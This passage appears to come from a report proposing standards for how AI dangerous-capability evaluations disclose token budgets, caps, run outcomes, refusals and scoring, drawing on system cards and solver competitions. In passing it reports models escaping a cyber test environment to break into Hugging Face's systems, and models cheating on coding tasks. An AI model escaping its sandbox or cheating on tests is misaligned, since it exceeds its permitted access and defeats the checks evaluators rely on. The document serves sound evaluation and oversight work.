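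Another objection, that any model would look dangerous with enough compute, holds for some tasks. A program that tries every four-digit code will open a lock in at most 10,000 attempts without being a dangerous AI system. But in Ruiloba Portilla's data, returns from extra inference diminished, and scores plateaued for the models released in every period. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget, so extra tokens didn't make weak models equal to strong ones. These results come mainly from question-and-answer and short programming benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence about hacking, where all ten models in AISI's tests were still improving at 50 million tokens.

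A better safeguard against false alarms is to state the budget in the threshold itself, as Anthropic does for AI research with its cost limit. A model that could replace the company's researchers only at 100 times their cost would not meet that part of the threshold. Evaluators can also give an older model or a simple search program the same budget. If either does as well as the new model, the score reflects the budget more than any new capability. CSIS similarly recommends measuring how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has, and notes that guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the misuse of AI models take a similar approach.

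Real attackers also face obstacles that most tests leave out. Defenders may detect them, a provider may close their accounts, and some attacks require materials or laboratory skills. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. So a high score on written tasks can overstate the danger.

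A low token cap represents these obstacles poorly because it stops all long attempts, including those that no defender would have noticed. Ending a run when the agent sets off an alarm represents detection better. Laboratory obstacles need separate evidence, such as trials with people.

In cyber attacks, the obstacles that tests leave out may be smaller than they seem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, which had real defences. Tests can also be harder than reality in some respects, since an attacker may have inside help, stolen passwords or a human expert who steps in when the agent gets stuck. The missing obstacles therefore don't necessarily make a test overstate what an attacker could do, and a developer cannot use them to dismiss a high score or justify a low cap on time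 or compute.

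## Report the result so that others can interpret it

Readers can judge whether a model is below a danger threshold only if they know its budget, how its runs ended and whether its score was still rising. A single percentage omits all three. For example, ExploitGym tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, lists scores on this test of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, but gives no budget for either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots Astra's success rate on the same test against output tokens, which shows how the score depends on the budget.

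The reporting standard proposed here has two tiers. Every evaluation report should include the minimum tier, which evaluators can mostly fill in from logs they already keep. The fuller tier is for results that a developer or government uses in a safety decision.

### The minimum

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every cap and its unit, including limits on single commands, model calls and grading | Comparing scores from very different budgets |
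| Number of tasks and runs per task | Mistaking luck for a difference between models |
| Share of runs that ended in each way | Counting every stopped run as a failure of the model |
| Attempts, submissions and feedback allowed | Confusing one success in several tries with reliable success |
| Scaffold and its handling of long conversations | Blaming the model for a weakness in the software around it |
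| Score at two or more budgets | Assuming that a ranking at one budget holds at others |
| Slope at the cap, with the number of late successes | Mistaking a score that is still rising for the model's limit |

It is easy to be unclear about units. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. The two counts are nearly the same if a model answers a short question in one call, but the total can be many times the output for an agent that rereads its conversation at every turn.

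Limits on grading can also change a score. In the main track of the 2020 SAT Competition, a solver that reported a formula as unsatisfiable had to supply a proof. Froleyks and colleagues report that the organisers gave the checking program 45,000 seconds per proof, nine times the solver's own limit. The checker still ran out of time in a few cases, and the solver got no credit for those instances.

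The way evaluators count refusals can decide whether a model passes a threshold. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 80%. The outside evaluator SecureBio excluded refusals when scoring its own tests of Astra, and excluding them here would give about 86%.

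Sometimes a different model answers in place of the one being evaluated. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt, its apps sent the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they turned on a similar fallback. Suppose the safeguards flag 20 of 100 runs, Fable solves 60 of the other 80, and Opus solves 10 of the 20. The score is 60% if flagged runs count as failures, 70% if Opus's answers count, and 75% if the flagged runs are excluded.

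Reports should also give separate counts of timeouts and cheating, because a run that timed out might have succeeded with more time, and a success by cheating is not evidence of the ability being tested. When Endor Labs, a security company, tested whether Fable 5 could write safe code, it recorded more timeouts than with any earlier combination of model and scaffold and confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks.

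The number of attempts can change a score greatly, and readers can't convert a score for one number of attempts into a score for another because tasks differ in difficulty. On SRE-Bench, where models analyse programs without seeing the source code, noze reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, instead gives a model credit for every stage of an attack it reached in any of five attempts, even if no single attempt reached them all.

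### A filled-in example

The table applies the minimum tier to an invented cyber evaluation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main cap | 20 million tokens per run, including repeated input |
| Other limits | 400 turns per run, 10 minutes per command, 16,000 output tokens per call |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks, three runs each |
| How the runs ended | 18% success, 22% token cap, 10% turn limit, 41% gave up or ran out of submissions, 9% refusal |
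| Attempts and feedback | Ten submissions per run, with feedback on each; 27 tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
| Scaffold | Command line and Python; summarises the conversation at 150,000 tokens |
| Score by budget | 5% at 2 million tokens, 10% at 5 million, 14% at 10 million, 18% at 20 million |
| Slope at the cap | 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens; 12 of 300 runs succeeded in the second half of the budget |

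Without this information, the headline would be:

"The model solved 18% of cyber tasks."

With it, the evaluator can write:

"With up to 20 million tokens per run, the model succeeded in 18% of runs. Token and turn limits stopped another 32%, so the success rate without those limits could have been from 18% to 50%. The success rate was still rising at the token limit."

If the danger threshold were 25%, the first headline would suggest that the model was safely below it, but the second shows that the test did not settle the question. Failing to report the turn limit would have lowered the upper bound from 50% to 40%.

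The 9% of runs that ended in refusals create a separate uncertainty. If all of them would have succeeded had the model not refused, the upper bound would be 59%. Raising the token limit cannot resolve this, but testing a version of the model that rarely refuses can. OpenAI used such a "helpful-only" version for several of its biology tests.

### The fuller tier

An evaluator should publish the whole success curve with confidence intervals, so that readers can find the score at whatever budget they consider realistic. In the example, the 95% confidence interval around the 18% score extends about 7.5 points in either direction, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

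A table with one row per run would let other researchers calculate the score at any lower cap, or combine the runs with later ones at a higher cap. Each row needs a task code, the number of tokens used before the run succeeded or stopped, and how the run ended. The table for the example would have only 300 rows.

The fuller tier also includes the cost per success in money, along with token counts and the prices used. According to OpenAI's card, the security company Irregular estimated that a success with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. That ratio helps compare the models, but it doesn't show who could afford an attack, because a success with Astra could cost $100, which almost anyone could afford, or $100,000, which most people could not.

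Reports should give the hardware, the test dates, and the exact versions of the model, tasks and grader. OpenAI changed its scoring of ExploitBench slightly between two system cards, which raised scores a little, and it replaced the grader for another cyber test because the public one made errors. The card explains both changes and includes a dated change log, which records that OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench after finding a faulty setting. Other developers could copy this practice.

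The report should also state which limits the agent knew about, since agents may stop sooner when they expect less time.

Finally, evaluators should fix the caps before testing and say that they did. Otherwise, in the example, a developer with a threshold of 15% could look at the curve and report the 14% at 10 million tokens instead of the 18% at 20 million. Evaluators may still have good reasons to raise a cap after seeing the first results, in which case they can report the score at both the planned cap and the new one.

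### What three evaluators disclosed

The table compares what a developer, a private evaluator and a government institute disclosed about results they published in 2026. The first two columns cover only the text of OpenAI's card, and its charts may add details. The last column covers the paper by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute.

| Minimum item | OpenAI on ExploitGym | Irregular, as summarised by OpenAI | McFadyen and colleagues |
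|---|---|---|---|
| Caps | Unit but no value | No | Yes |
| Tasks and runs per task | Tasks only | Tasks only | Yes |
| How runs ended | No | No | Yes, except on the cyber tests |
| Attempts and feedback | No | No | Yes |
| Scaffold and context handling | No | No | Yes |
| Two or more budgets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Slope at the cap | Only from the chart | No | Whether it was above 1 point |

This sample is too small to describe the whole field, and the comparison favours McFadyen and colleagues because their paper is about the effect of budgets. Even so, their table of how runs ended omits the two cyber tests, where readers would most need that information to judge danger.

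OpenAI discloses different details for different evaluations in the card. For ExploitGym, it reports that runs had no limit on clock time but had a maximum number of tokens, which the text does not give. It reports the number of attempts for ExploitBench and SRE-Bench.

The missing caps do not weaken OpenAI's conclusion that Astra has critical cyber capability, because a success shows that a model can do something whatever the limit was. In one test, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break into a widely used web browser. It took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, so the first 29 hours could include up to 1,856 hours of subagent work. With token counts, readers could tell how much computation the attack needed.

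Caps matter more for results that OpenAI interprets as below a threshold. Astra solved 78% of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, which was below the company's indicative threshold for high capability in AI self-improvement. The text on this test includes neither a cap nor the number of runs that reached one. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so if caps ended runs on even a few of the nine unsolved problems, the score without caps could have been noticeably higher.

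Irregular's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, but none of the seven hardest, and it never broke into a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, saw it break into a browser and a hardened operating system. The difference could come from the targets, the time allowed or the number of subagents, but readers can't tell which without knowing Irregular's caps and scaffold.

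Kassianik and colleagues show that an evaluator can disclose much of this for ordinary cyber tests. They report the numbers of tasks, runs, permitted answers and refusals, along with scores at $0.80 and $2.10. Readers can therefore calculate that, between those budgets, scores rise at a rate of about 25 points per tenfold increase in spending for DeepSeek v4 Flash and about 6 for GPT-5.5.

### Other reporting proposals

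McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, documenting the protocol, and justifying it by the purpose of the test. The minimum tier follows these recommendations closely and adds the share of runs that ended in each way. The researchers published these shares for their main experiment but did not include them in their recommendations. Without them, a reader cannot calculate the upper bound in the example.

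They also suggest separating gains in reach, reliability and efficiency where possible. This could be a useful addition to the fuller tier, but it requires several runs per task, so a small evaluation may not be able to do it well.

UK AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by testing whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. It also reports how reach and reliability change with budget, to distinguish a model with low capability from one that had too few resources. A published minimum would give evaluators a common starting point and make an unusually low cap easy to spot.

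But reach can level off while the score is still rising. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 tasks at both 10 million and 50 million tokens, but its success rate on those tasks rises from 50% to 80%. Its reach stays at 40%, while its overall score rises from 20% to 32%. Evaluators should therefore also check whether the score is still rising. The minimum will need regular updates, because newer models tend to make use of larger budgets.

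Another approach is to audit what developers disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records the scope and methods of developers' tests. Its entries on cyber tests include access to tools such as Bash and Python, performance baselines, threat modelling and how the developer constructed the challenges. These details help readers judge whether a test is relevant to real attacks, but a developer could disclose all of them without stating any time or compute limits. Future auditors should therefore ask directly about those limits and how runs ended.

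Developers could include all of this in the kinds of documents they already publish. For example, the cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate subsections on elicitation and outside testing, and the minimum table would fit in either.

### What solver competitions publish

Solver competitions publish more about each result than most AI evaluators do. For the 2026 pseudo-Boolean solver competition, CRIL lists each solver's version, its PAR-2 score, the number of instances it solved, and its total, median and average running times. It reports these in both CPU and clock time, and a separate view shows the results on each instance.

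Readers can learn a lot from the summary figures alone. In one category, the leading solver had a median CPU time of 0.51 seconds but an average of 59.7 seconds per solved instance, because a few instances took far longer than the rest. OR-Tools CP-SAT used 2.9 seconds of CPU time for every second of clock time, so it was using several cores. In another category, one version of the solver AY solved 35 of 60 instances and another solved 40, so a result for "AY" without a version number would be ambiguous.

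The SAT Competition's rules also make results easier to check. In 2020, entrants to the main track had to publish their source code, describe their methods and contribute 20 new instances. The organisers could not enter their own solvers. They published how they chose the instances, taking a similar number from each contributor and balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. Afterwards, they released the instances so that anyone could repeat the runs.

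Each author could submit at most four sequential solvers to the competition. Without such a limit, a team could enter dozens of slightly different versions and win by chance. Evaluators who try many scaffolds and report the best result could also be reporting a lucky run, so they should say how many they tried. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the best result is still the relevant one if new runs reproduce it, because attackers can also try many scaffolds.

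AI developers usually test their own models and rarely publish the weights, so they cannot copy all of these rules. The 2020 competition had a separate track for closed-source solvers. The organisers ran this track only on new instances, because its rules allowed solvers to look up stored answers to old ones. The same solvers came top in this track and the main one, which suggests that including old instances had not distorted the top of the main ranking.

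Closed AI models need new tasks for the same reason. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it. noze lists a score of 39.0% for Astra on a version with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. The two scores may be based on different scoring rules, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how much the model had memorised.

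### When the tasks are secret

Evaluators often cannot release cyber or biological tasks, because the tasks could help attackers or end up in the training data of future models. But they can publish every item in the minimum tier without revealing a task. OpenAI did something similar for Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. It withheld the names of the software while it reported the flaws to the people responsible for it, but still published results by type of target. Astra succeeded on four of five runtimes (programs that run other code), five of 14 file parsers and one of three network proxies.

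Some details in the fuller tier need more care. A table of runs with coded task names is usually harmless, but if a category contains only one or two tasks, readers may be able to guess the target. Attackers could also use a precise cost per success to work out how much to spend. The evaluator can merge small categories, publish a success curve for each larger one, and give costs in broad bands such as $100 to $1,000. Once developers have fixed the underlying flaws, the evaluator can release retired tasks, much as solver competitions release their instances afterwards.

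The evaluator can share the full records confidentially with a government institute or another trusted reviewer. UK AISI already shares its work on compute budgets with international partners to improve evaluation and reporting. The reviewer can check a random sample of runs instead of reading every transcript. If the published endings are correct for all 20 runs in a sample, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of all published endings are wrong.

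Evaluators can prove that they fixed the caps of a secret test in advance. Before testing, they publish the full protocol's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its text. The hash does not reveal the protocol as long as the text includes a long random string. Afterwards, a reviewer with the protocol can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If the evaluators had changed a cap from 20 million tokens to 10 million, the two would not match.
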